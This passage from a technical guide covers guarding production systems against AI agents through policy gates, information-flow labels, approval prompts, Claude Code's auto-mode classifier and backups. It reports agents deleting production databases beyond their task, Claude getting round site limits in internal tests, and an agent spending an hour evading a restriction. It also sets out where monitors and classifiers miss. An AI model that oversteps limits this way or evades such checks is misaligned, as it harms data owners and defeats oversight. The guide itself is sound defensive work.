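More rules protecting backup settings and the tags themselves could close the fourth and fifth gaps. The safer version of the rule closes the fifth gap as written, but it doesn't stop an agent that first changes the tag to "test". The last gap needs a change in access, because Terraform rules don't apply to requests that bypass Terraform. For the same reason, this rule would not have helped PocketOS, Replit or the Supabase website.

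Terraform has a similar setting, `prevent_destroy`, which makes a plan fail if it would delete a particular resource. The setting is in the configuration files that an infrastructure agent normally edits, and it stops working if the agent removes the resource's whole block. To avoid the same problem, the policy file should be somewhere the agent cannot write.

### Tracking where a value came from

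A gate can also check where the information behind a request came from, which is called information-flow control. The system labels data by how sensitive or trustworthy it is, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them when the agent calls a tool. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, describes the goal as stopping untrusted data from influencing privileged calls, memory and changes to a system without authorisation.

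Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Progent, influenced much of the later work. In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model handles only the user's trusted instructions, while a second reads untrusted material. A custom interpreter then checks how each value may be used. CaMeL would treat two identical email addresses differently if one came from the user and the other from a web page, whereas a plain rule on a tool call's arguments would not distinguish them. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, applies programmable rules to tool calls and limits them to what the task needs.

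Later systems differ in what they label and where they check it. Fides attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to data, and Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources have influenced a tool's sensitive arguments. *SPA* (2026) explains that the model's context usually takes the combined label of everything the model has read, and the system checks each later call against that label. Richer policies can express finer distinctions, but their guarantees depend on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

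*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) puts the check in ordinary code that runs when the agent calls a tool, even if an attacker has fooled the model. The paper criticises Fides for leaving enforcement to the language model. That criticism is hard to reconcile with *From Agent Traces to Trust*, which describes Fides as enforcing its labels during execution.

Most of this research concerns attackers and leaks, but a rule about where credentials and files come from could also prevent some accidents. A system that accepted only credentials issued for the task would have refused the stray token at PocketOS. Such a rule would have helped less at DataTalks.Club, where the misleading state file came from an archive the user had supplied.

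Labels also tend to spread. Once an agent has read one confidential record, everything it produces may count as confidential, and the policy starts to block harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this effect without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their main experiments, groups of agents carried out 1,000 invented tasks of 20 tool calls each, and any agent that received sensitive information stayed marked as sensitive. The researchers measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. A real policy would not block all of these calls.

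The way the agents were connected affected the result. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, sending messages through a central coordinator instead of direct links raised the share by about five percentage points. Adding agents reduced the spread of labels, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Restricting the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No arrangement removed the problem, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label. Declassification requires a person or a program to judge when lowering a label is safe, which fixed rules were supposed to avoid.

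### A gate with four separate roles

Jing built a complete gate and measured what it stopped and what drawbacks it had. The design divides the work among a planner that drafts actions, a policy gate that checks them against its rules, an executor that runs the approved ones, and an auditor that reviews the log afterwards. The agent cannot write to the gate, its 17-rule policy file or the log.

Requests are either shell commands or "structured intents", which specify an operation from a fixed list, along with full file paths and typed arguments. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact contents of the file to be run. When the gate approves a file, it calculates a digest (a short fingerprint) of the contents, and the executor calculates the digest again before running the file. If the agent has edited the file in between, the digests differ.

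The benchmark has 313 cases on one Windows computer: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise dangerous commands, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing assumes that the agent is hostile or under an attacker's control. The attack figures below cover the 117 disguised commands that could have run.

| Set-up | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
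|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules that match the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full gate without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full gate with the operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Matching text stopped more than half of the attacks, which is more than its reputation might suggest. The fall from 30.8% to 7.7% came from the sandbox alone, since it was the only difference between the last two set-ups. The sandbox restricts which files a process can change, so rewording the command doesn't get around it. Jing acknowledges that the four-role design doesn't account for the whole improvement.

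The figures in the table come from the gate's decisions and a model of the sandbox, not from running every command. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised commands against a relocated copy of the real set-up. Of the 66 that gave a usable test of the sandbox, five (7.6%) had an effect. The close match with 7.7% is partly luck, because the model had predicted five entirely different commands.

One of the five commands exposed a serious weakness by deleting a decoy file on a different drive from the agent's workspace, without any warning. The sandbox blocked writing outside the workspace on every drive, but it blocked deletion only on the drive that held the workspace. An owner should therefore test deletion directly and not assume that a sandbox that blocks writing also blocks deletion. Three of the other commands deleted files inside the workspace, where the agent was allowed to make changes and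 a sandbox has no way to distinguish the files somebody needs from the rest.

Jing counts a request as a success for the attacker whenever the gate refers it to a person, because an unsupervised agent might approve its own request. This makes the gate look worse than it would if an attentive person answered. But the deployed version also had a false-allow rate of 23.0%, apparently measured on the openly dangerous operations, and this rate deserves as much attention as the 7.7%.

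The same way of counting especially penalizes the language models in the comparison. Jing gave three models a written instruction to require approval before any dangerous action and had each judge 150 cases five times. By majority vote, Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. But these figures count a request for confirmation as permitting the attack. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, yet it requested confirmation in 32.7% of all its answers. The results apply if nobody reads those requests, but they exaggerate the danger for an owner who does.

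The models were also inconsistent. At the setting meant to minimise randomness, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. An owner who tests a written instruction once therefore learns little about what the model will do with it next time. The gate's rules always give the same decision for the same request and policy.

The checks refused six of 54 normal tasks (11.1%), though with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.2% to 22.2%. An initial figure of 20.4% was too high because the model of the sandbox had treated some read-only commands as writes. None of the six refusals came from the policy rules. Jing traces them to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed changes in the workspace and the temporary folder, and the sandbox, which allowed them only in the session's working folder. Making the two agree should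 let some of these tasks through without weakening the rules.

The gate runs without using a model, while the language models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The log lost 9.66% of its entries when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did, until Jing added a lock that allowed only one write at a time. A redesign cut the time to find a recent approval among 50,000 entries from 164 milliseconds to under one.

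Tests that actually ran commands found several faults that the design review had missed. In an early version, an agent could get a harmless file approved, replace its contents and have the executor run the new version. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. A programming error also made the gate refuse certain requests every time, which looked like strictness. During one experiment with the sandbox off, two test commands reached the live set-up and deleted a protected file, the kind of accident the gate is meant to prevent. Jing then restored the file.

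The 7.7% figure does not estimate how often an ordinary agent would get a harmful command through. An agent acting on a mistake has no reason to disguise its request, so the gate may stop it more reliably if a rule covers the target. But a mistaken command passes every check if its target is permitted.

### Rules that fall out of date

A gate protects only the systems that its rules describe. Gaps can appear when a company adds a second cloud provider, renames its environments from "production" to "live", or forgets to remove an exception made for a weekend migration. After the renaming, the Terraform rule above would still run but would no longer block any changes.

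Rules can also become outdated. Engineers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said that workarounds for a weak model can become "shackles" on a stronger one. In the accompanying survey, 67.9% rated it effective to separate lasting parts of the harness from those that only compensate for a current model's weaknesses. A ban on deleting the customer database should last, because the data is valuable whichever model is running. If an agent was limited to five commands only because an older model lost track after six, that limit can be removed.

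Keeping the rules in version control lets the owner see who changed them and why. Each rule should have at least two tests, one with an action it must block and one with an action it must allow, and both should run after any change to the rules, the tools or the names of environments. The first test should actually try to delete a decoy, since Jing's worst faults did not show until something ran. Exceptions should expire on a set date unless someone renews them.

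### When the agent meets a refusal

An agent trained to finish tasks may treat a refusal as one more error to fix. This is often right, as when the gate rejects a misspelt name and the agent corrects it and tries again. It is dangerous when the gate refuses because the action exceeds the agent's authority.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such incidents into four categories, two of which involve Claude getting round limits on what it could reach. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, but it still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic doesn't name the organisations involved and withholds details, so outsiders can't easily tell how persistent the model was.

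An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* described a production agent that spent nearly an hour trying to get past a restriction on broadcasting messages, and succeeded. Another said that teams know such risks but "run with our eyes closed" for efficiency. In the paper's survey, 80.8% of respondents said that enforcing high-risk limits below the prompt, such as by intercepting tool calls and restricting access, is effective. That figure measures the opinions of people who build agents, not how often the limits hold.

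The wording of a refusal can make another attempt less likely. "Error: command contains 'destroy'" invites the agent to rephrase the command, and a bare "permission denied" looks like a fault in the set-up. A better message describes the forbidden effect and offers a legitimate next step:

> Refused: this plan would delete the production database billing-main. The limit applies to the database, so do not try another command, tool or credential. This request changed nothing. Continue with any work that does not need the deletion, or use request_approval to ask the owner.

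A model may ignore the message, since it is only an instruction. But in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, giving blocked agents a tool for reaching a person sharply reduced their unsafe requests, which suggests that the message's last sentence is worth including. If the request failed because of a typing error or a temporary outage, the message should include that reason and allow a retry.

One refusal should not normally end the run, since Jing's set-up refused about one normal task in nine. The harness should stop the run when the agent tries to achieve the same forbidden effect another way, looks for a credential it was not given, or tries to change the policy, the log or the sandbox. It should also stop the run if the gate can no longer write to its log. The gate has to compare the targets it has resolved to recognise a second attempt, because the new command may look nothing like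 the first.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a strict version of this that the company applies to its own tests. A classifier detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The system then blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because a classifier is a trained model, it can misjudge a case that a fixed rule would decide consistently. However, an owner can attach the same response to a fixed rule.

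A gate can count only the attempts that reach it. In its review of recent evaluations, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling, but it did find that models had exploited mistakes in the sandbox's configuration. If an agent finds a route that the gate does not cover, the gate records no refusal, and only the limits on the agent's credentials and network access still restrict it.

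If the harness stops an agent by killing Terraform halfway through a change, it can leave a system partly rebuilt. The executor should therefore finish or safely reverse the current operation before the harness withdraws the agent's access. The person who takes over needs the log and a list of what has already changed. The gate should keep its record of refusals for the whole task, because an agent restarted in a new session may have no record of its earlier requests.

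## Choosing who approves risky actions: a person or a reviewing model

A fixed rule can stop an agent from deleting a production database, but deciding whether "cancel my old jobs" covers a particular job takes judgement. That judgement can come from a person answering an approval prompt or from a second model reviewing the request. Anthropic has published the most data on both, because Claude Code relied on prompts until August 2026 and now uses a reviewing model by default. Because Anthropic sells Claude Code, its favourable figures need checking against outside work.

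### Why attention to prompts fades

Under the old default, Claude Code asked the user for approval before running most commands or changing files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them.

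The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is still loose, since people often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which is rarely a reason to reject a single command.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of those rules cover Python or Node and so approve almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns vendors that such behaviour may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

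Even an attentive user may have little information about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear (some reports fall into both groups). A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Wang and colleagues observe that most prompts in commercial products show one line of raw command, while file edits and plans get more informative displays.

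### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It began in March 2026 as a research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each request goes through these steps:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action and an ask rule forces a prompt. Allow rules let an action through, but auto mode ignores those broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
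2. Read-only actions and ordinary file edits in the working directory go ahead without review.
3. Almost everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage objects, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

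The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use, but it also lets more overeager actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, Anthropic found that the first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process would block only 0.4%. On 52 real overeager actions, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the full process could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

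The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's rules file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the results of its tool calls because they may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

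This has a serious drawback for production work. Suppose an agent lists a provider's volumes and then deletes one by its identifier. The classifier receives the identifier but not the list that would show which environment the volume belongs to. Anthropic has partly addressed this for Git. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an owner can also attach notes to a tool's results for the classifier to read. A script could use these notes to label each listed volume as staging or production.

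By default, the classifier blocks production deployments and migrations, `terraform destroy`, any Terraform plan that destroys resources, and mass deletion in cloud storage. It also blocks deletion of a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. It allows an agent to read a credential from an `.env` file and send it to the matching service. Under these rules, the clearest reason to stop the PocketOS deletion would be that nobody had named the volume, not that the agent had found a stray token.

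A user can lift most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example that "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push (which overwrites the shared history of a Git project), but "force-push this branch" does. Owners can add "hard deny" rules that no request overrides, though the classifier still has to recognise that a rule applies. A deny rule in the permission settings is firmer because it takes effect before the classifier runs.

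After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and brings back the prompts until the user approves an action. If nobody is available to answer, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working, whereas under the March design Claude Code ended the run.

Most refusals now contain only the words "Blocked by classifier", so the agent doesn't learn what to avoid. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That is a poor default for operations work, where agents often change the wrong object when a request is vague. Claude still asks if the request explicitly depends on asking, so an owner should write that requirement into the task.

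### What 1,053 testers caught

Anthropic compared the classifier with people in a controlled study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

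The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 and people alone caught 6, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

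If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. People caught 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

The result is very different if a person can overrule the classifier. If every blocked command had gone to these testers for a final decision, their answers would have let 800 of the 937 through, leaving only 137 blocked, or 13% of the total. The testers had no warning that the classifier had objected, and one would presumably have made them look harder. Still, an owner should be careful about giving a busy user a one-click way past a block. Claude Code lists recent blocks and lets the user retry one with manual approval.

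Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance, because even early in a session they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Their rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

One likely reason is that the testers were not working on their own systems. A tester in an artificial environment has no customers or data to lose and may not know which commands are unusual there. An engineer responsible for a live database would probably do better, though we can't tell from the study by how much. The study's 89% figure covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how much harmless work the classifier would have interrupted.

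### Flagged sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the sessions for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Of these sessions, 6.3% of the manually approved ones and 2.4% of the auto mode ones contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database.

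Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers people's own work, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the approval mode because users chose their own mode. Cautious users may well choose manual approval for production systems, where a mistake does more damage. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure the chance of serious harm in an ordinary session.

In a two-week exercise, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate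 fell from 12% to 7%.

The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But these were deliberate attacks, and an agent that has confused two databases doesn't behave like an attacker. Willison (2026) also reports that an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, got past auto mode in August, and recommends sandboxing agents and keeping cloud credentials away from them.

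### A much worse result on ambiguous requests

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested auto mode on requests where the user's aim was clear but its limits were easy to overstep (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 prompts for four operations jobs: deleting old Git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit they were, how many objects they seemed to cover and how much was at stake. For each prompt, they specified which objects the agent was allowed to change.

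Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools. It tried 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them affected objects outside the user's authority. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| Route | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
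| File edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Whether a classifier reviews an action can depend on how the agent carries it out. In one example, a user wanted to cancel a job for ticket 4812, but the agent targeted a job for ticket 4819. The classifier blocked the agent when it used the cancel command, but did not review its deletion of the same job's entry from `jobs.json`. The agent tended to edit such files when it couldn't find the expected command, and was not trying to evade the classifier.

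Those unreviewed edits probably make the 81% figure overstate the risk to cloud data. In the cleanup task, 49 of the 51 unsafe edits changed a local file that stood in for a cloud storage service. Editing a local file would not delete anything from a real service, so the 70.3% miss rate on reviewed actions is a better guide to that risk. Unreviewed edits are a real risk where local files control live systems, as with Terraform configuration, although the classifier would still review the later command that applies the edit.

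Auto mode only slightly raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with all checks bypassed to 32.8%. Nearly all the gain came from restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. Higher stakes made the classifier block more of both safe and unsafe actions. It wrongly blocked 9.2% of safe actions in low-risk settings and 34.8% in high-risk ones, where it still missed 74.7% of unsafe actions.

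The study used one model, ran each prompt once and relied on another model to judge the actions, although a human reviewer agreed with 44 of 50 sampled judgements. It was also a stress test, so its rates do not predict what happens in ordinary use.

### Why the classifier did well in one test and badly in the other

In Anthropic's tests, the commands were obviously dangerous, so the classifier only had to recognise danger. In the stress test, the command to cancel somebody else's job differed from the command to cancel the user's own by only a few characters in the name, so the classifier had to know exactly what the user had authorised.

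Misjudged consent also caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined among its 52 real cases. In the stress test, the classifier also lacked the tool results that might have shown who owned each job.

Neither study shows that people would handle ambiguous requests better, because Ji, Li and colleagues did not test theirs on human reviewers. But the person who owns the jobs has an advantage over even the most attentive paid tester, because the owner knows which jobs are theirs. That knowledge helps only if the prompt names the job and the owner reads it.

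Auto mode also changed after the April test. Its default classifier moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, and the classifier now receives more information about the state of a Git project. Anthropic added several relevant rules in versions 2.1.195 to 2.1.205, the last of which was current in mid-July. One blocks commands on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. Another protects databases and similar resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. A third blocks forced deletion of a folder when the classifier can't determine which folder the command would delete.

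These rules address some of the failures found in the stress test, but the test covered the earlier version, so its results don't measure how well the rules work. The gap for file edits remains. Anthropic now sends edits to certain sensitive files, such as Git's configuration, to the classifier, but ordinary edits in the working directory still skip it.

The largest change was in who uses auto mode. In August it became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and by December it was the default for interactive terminal sessions in general. Many people therefore now rely on a reviewing model without having chosen to, because neither they nor their organisation has set a different mode.

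### Arranging approval for production work

For ordinary coding, the evidence favours auto mode over approving prompts out of habit, and even more strongly over no checks at all. For production infrastructure, however, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. This advice is compatible with its study's finding that people catch one dangerous command in seven, because carefully reviewing a few changes to one's own system differs from answering hundreds of prompts.

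Some engineers already reserve human approval for riskier work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode when a session involves Terraform or AWS and checks each tool call by hand. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a prototype that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a colleague in Slack. Both accounts come from Anthropic's customer stories, so they illustrate the arrangement but don't show that it prevents damage.

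It is better for a person to approve an agent's plan than each command, because a plan contains something they can disagree with, such as "delete these three databases". In Claude Code, the user can approve a plan and leave the individual steps to auto mode.

People can also approve plans too readily. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) studied 50 data analysts working with an agent that favoured a randomly chosen one of two defensible options on each of several decisions. The analysts went with its preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%, and 77% later repeated its arguments when justifying their choices. Following the agent was not a mistake in itself, because neither option was wrong, but the result suggests that a reviewer who reads only the agent's case for a plan will usually accept it. A production plan should therefore come with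 a list of affected resources that the gate has looked up independently.

**Approval prompts should be rare.** A sandbox can remove the need for many of them, and Anthropic has reported that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The remaining prompts should be reserved for important actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) makes this point using simulations in which each prompt made users more likely to approve the next one. The best policy varied with how quickly the simulated users tired, so the simulations don't give an ideal number of prompts.

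In Claude Code, an ask rule keeps a human checkpoint inside auto mode. This one forces a prompt before Terraform applies any change:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(terraform apply *)"]
  }
}
```

The classifier cannot approve a matching command on the user's behalf. However, the rule matches the text of a command, so a script that runs Terraform may not trigger it. A checkpoint that must always apply should therefore be enforced at the credential, outside the harness.

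**Show the target and the consequence.** Had PocketOS had a gate that looked up the volume first, its prompt might have read:

> Delete the volume "bookings" in PRODUCTION? It holds the live customer database, and an application wrote to it one minute ago. The provider offers no way to undo this request. The task was to "fix the credential error in staging". Approve or refuse?

The mismatch between the task and the target is now easy to notice. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable, which helps a busy person decide where to focus.

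Some dangers only appear over several steps, such as turning off a database's backups and then deleting the database. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to the earlier actions it builds on and shows their combined consequence. In production, a request for approval to delete a database should at least mention any change to its backups earlier in the task.

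**A second person should approve irreversible production changes.** Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro incident. Review helps most when the reviewer knows the system, did not write the request and checks the target without relying on the agent's summary. At DataTalks.Club, a colleague who had not followed Grigorev's conversation with Claude might have checked the list of resources first.

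Adding a second inattentive reviewer achieves little. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25%. In practice they would probably catch fewer, since each may assume the other has looked. None of the studies above tested two-person review, so the case for it rests on the principle of separation of privilege and on making the second check different from the first. For example, the second reviewer could open the provider's own console and type the name of the resource to be deleted.

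The executor must refuse to act until it has two approvals for the exact same change, both from accounts that the agent cannot use. Otherwise, an agent running in a developer's logged-in session might supply one of the approvals itself. Auto mode relies on a model to block an agent from approving its own code changes, but the service that stores the code can usually enforce that rule with certainty.

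These measures work best in proportion to the possible damage:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Work in a sandbox without production credentials | Nobody; the sandbox limits the damage |
| Changes to shared development systems | The reviewing model |
| Production changes that the owner can easily reverse | One person approves a plan with named targets; the model reviews each step |
| Irreversible production changes | Two people approve the exact change, and the model can still block it |

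Waiting for a second person to approve an action slows work, especially at night. During an outage, an owner could let the engineer on call approve restarts and other reversible repairs alone. Permanent deletion can nearly always wait until a second person is available to approve it.

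## Making deletion slow and recoverable

Two people can approve the wrong deletion, and a gate can allow it because someone tagged the database incorrectly. The owner can still recover the data if the provider keeps it for another two days, or if a copy exists where the agent cannot reach it. These measures work even when every earlier judgement was wrong, because they apply to all deletions and let the owner decide afterwards which ones to reverse.

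*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives some idea of how often people lack such protection. Among reported cases of file damage and leaks with a known outcome, 40% were wholly or partly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. People probably publicly report damage less often when they can reverse it quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is likely lower.

### Protections the agent can switch off

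Most recovery measures can be turned off, and an agent may do so halfway through a clean-up. The owner should therefore check whether the agent's credential allows it to disable or change each one.

| Measure | How it helps | How the agent's credential could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Soft delete | The provider removes the data only after a set period | By purging the data early or shortening the period |
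| Deletion protection | The provider refuses to delete the resource while a setting is on | By turning the setting off first |
| Versioned storage | Deleting or overwriting a file leaves the older version in place | By deleting the old versions, or adding a rule that expires them |
| Backup in another account, under other credentials | A copy survives whatever happens in the production account | Only if the agent can also reach a credential for the backup account |
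| Staged changes | Nothing happens until someone releases the changes | By releasing them itself, or by using an interface that does not stage them |

Permission to delete a resource is often separate from permission to change its protection, but owners may grant both without realising it. On AWS, for example, deletion protection is an ordinary database setting, so an agent allowed to modify databases, perhaps to resize them, can also turn the protection off.

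A backup in another account is the strongest of these measures, because a production credential gives no control over it. A program in the backup account should fetch the copies, so that production never holds a credential for that account. The decryption key should also be kept there, because the copies are useless without it. Some storage services can also lock a copy until a set date, so that even an administrator cannot delete it. The owner then has to pay for the copy until that date and cannot remove a customer's personal data from it, even if the customer asks.

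Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, so a local repository is not a reliable backup, although developers sometimes treat it as one. A remote copy protects the history only if the agent cannot overwrite that copy too.

### Railway's two routes to the same deletion

If the agent had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard instead of its API, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

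Soft delete is more reliable when it is built into the service that performs the deletion, because every request passes through that service, whichever interface it comes from. An owner who uses a provider other than Railway can test this in a few minutes by creating a scrap volume, deleting it with the kind of token the agent has, and trying to restore it. The owner should also try to purge a deleted volume early with the same kind of token. This is worth testing on Railway too, because Railway doesn't say in either of its posts whether a token can purge a volume early.

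Railway's staged changes had the same gap. In the dashboard, removing a database takes effect only after the user reviews and deploys the staged changes. The PocketOS agent's API request bypassed that step.

Soft delete for volumes also cannot undo damage inside a volume. At SaaStr and on the Supabase website, the database remained in place but lost its contents, so there was no deleted volume to restore. Only a backup or a log of changes can reverse that kind of loss.

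### Noticing before the window closes

An undo period helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes an archive at 18:00 on a Friday and the provider keeps it for 48 hours, the archive is permanently lost at 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before anyone returns to work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that, in cases where it was known when users noticed the damage, most noticed immediately, but about 10% noticed only later.

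The provider, or a program outside the agent's control, should therefore tell a person about every scheduled deletion. The undo period should be longer than the longest time that nobody is working. Keeping deleted data for a month costs a month's storage, which is usually less than losing the data would cost.

For planned clean-ups, the owner can cut off access to a database some weeks before deleting it. Anything that still depends on the database will then fail while the data still exists. The wait should cover at least one run of any monthly job, such as payroll or invoicing.

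### What DataTalks.Club changed

Grigorev had relied on Amazon's automated snapshots, which disappeared from his account along with the database. While he waited for AWS to recover a snapshot, he set up backups that Terraform does not manage, so `terraform destroy` does not delete them. Some are in S3, Amazon's file storage, with versioning switched on.

He also began testing a backup every night. AWS makes its automated backup at 02:00. At about 03:00, a small program creates a new database from that backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then runs a simple query, such as counting the rows in a table. If the query succeeds, the system stops the new database, so he pays only for its storage, and then deletes the previous day's copy. He therefore always has a recently restored copy he could put into service.

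This test would reveal a missing or unreadable backup, which an owner might otherwise discover only in an emergency. It might miss an empty table, because a query that counts zero rows still succeeds, but comparing the count with the previous night's would catch that. The test also covers only Amazon's automated backup, and Grigorev mentions no similar test for the copies in S3.

Grigorev also moved Terraform's state file to S3. Terraform now reads the same list of resources from any computer, so changing laptops should not create duplicates again. This does not make `terraform destroy` safer, because the shared file lists the entire production system. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

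These protections all appear to be in one AWS account, which is the main remaining weakness. An agent with an administrator credential for that account could turn off deletion protection, delete the stored versions and remove the restored copy. Grigorev was considering separate accounts for development and production in his new project, but an account that holds only backups would address this more directly.

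### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is how much recent data the owner loses, measured as the time between the newest usable copy and the damage. The recovery time is how long the service is down.

Suppose an agent deletes a database at 23:00, roughly when the DataTalks.Club deletion happened, and someone notices at once. Restoring a full backup takes 30 minutes, and replaying a day's changes takes another hour.

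| Arrangement | Newest usable copy | Recovery point | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup at 02:00 | 02:00 that day | 21 hours | 30 minutes |
| Nightly backup, plus a continuous log of changes copied to other storage every five minutes | 22:55 or later | Up to 5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Backup stored on the deleted volume | None, unless an older copy exists elsewhere | Everything since that older copy | Unknown |

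With only a nightly backup, the owner loses half a day's data on average and almost a full day's in the worst case. Continuous logging greatly reduces the loss but lengthens the repair. After a deletion at 23:00, for example, someone has to restore the 02:00 backup and then replay 21 hours of changes, stopping just before the deletion because the log contains that too. A live replica cannot replace the log or the backup, since it usually copies a mistaken deletion within seconds.

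PocketOS seemed to be in the position described in the table's last row until Railway recovered the newer data.

Recovery at DataTalks.Club took about 24 hours, most of it spent waiting for AWS. Grigorev now keeps a restored copy, which would reduce this to the time needed to start a stopped database and redirect users to it. The copy would not improve the recovery point, because it comes from the same 02:00 backup.

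### What cannot be undone

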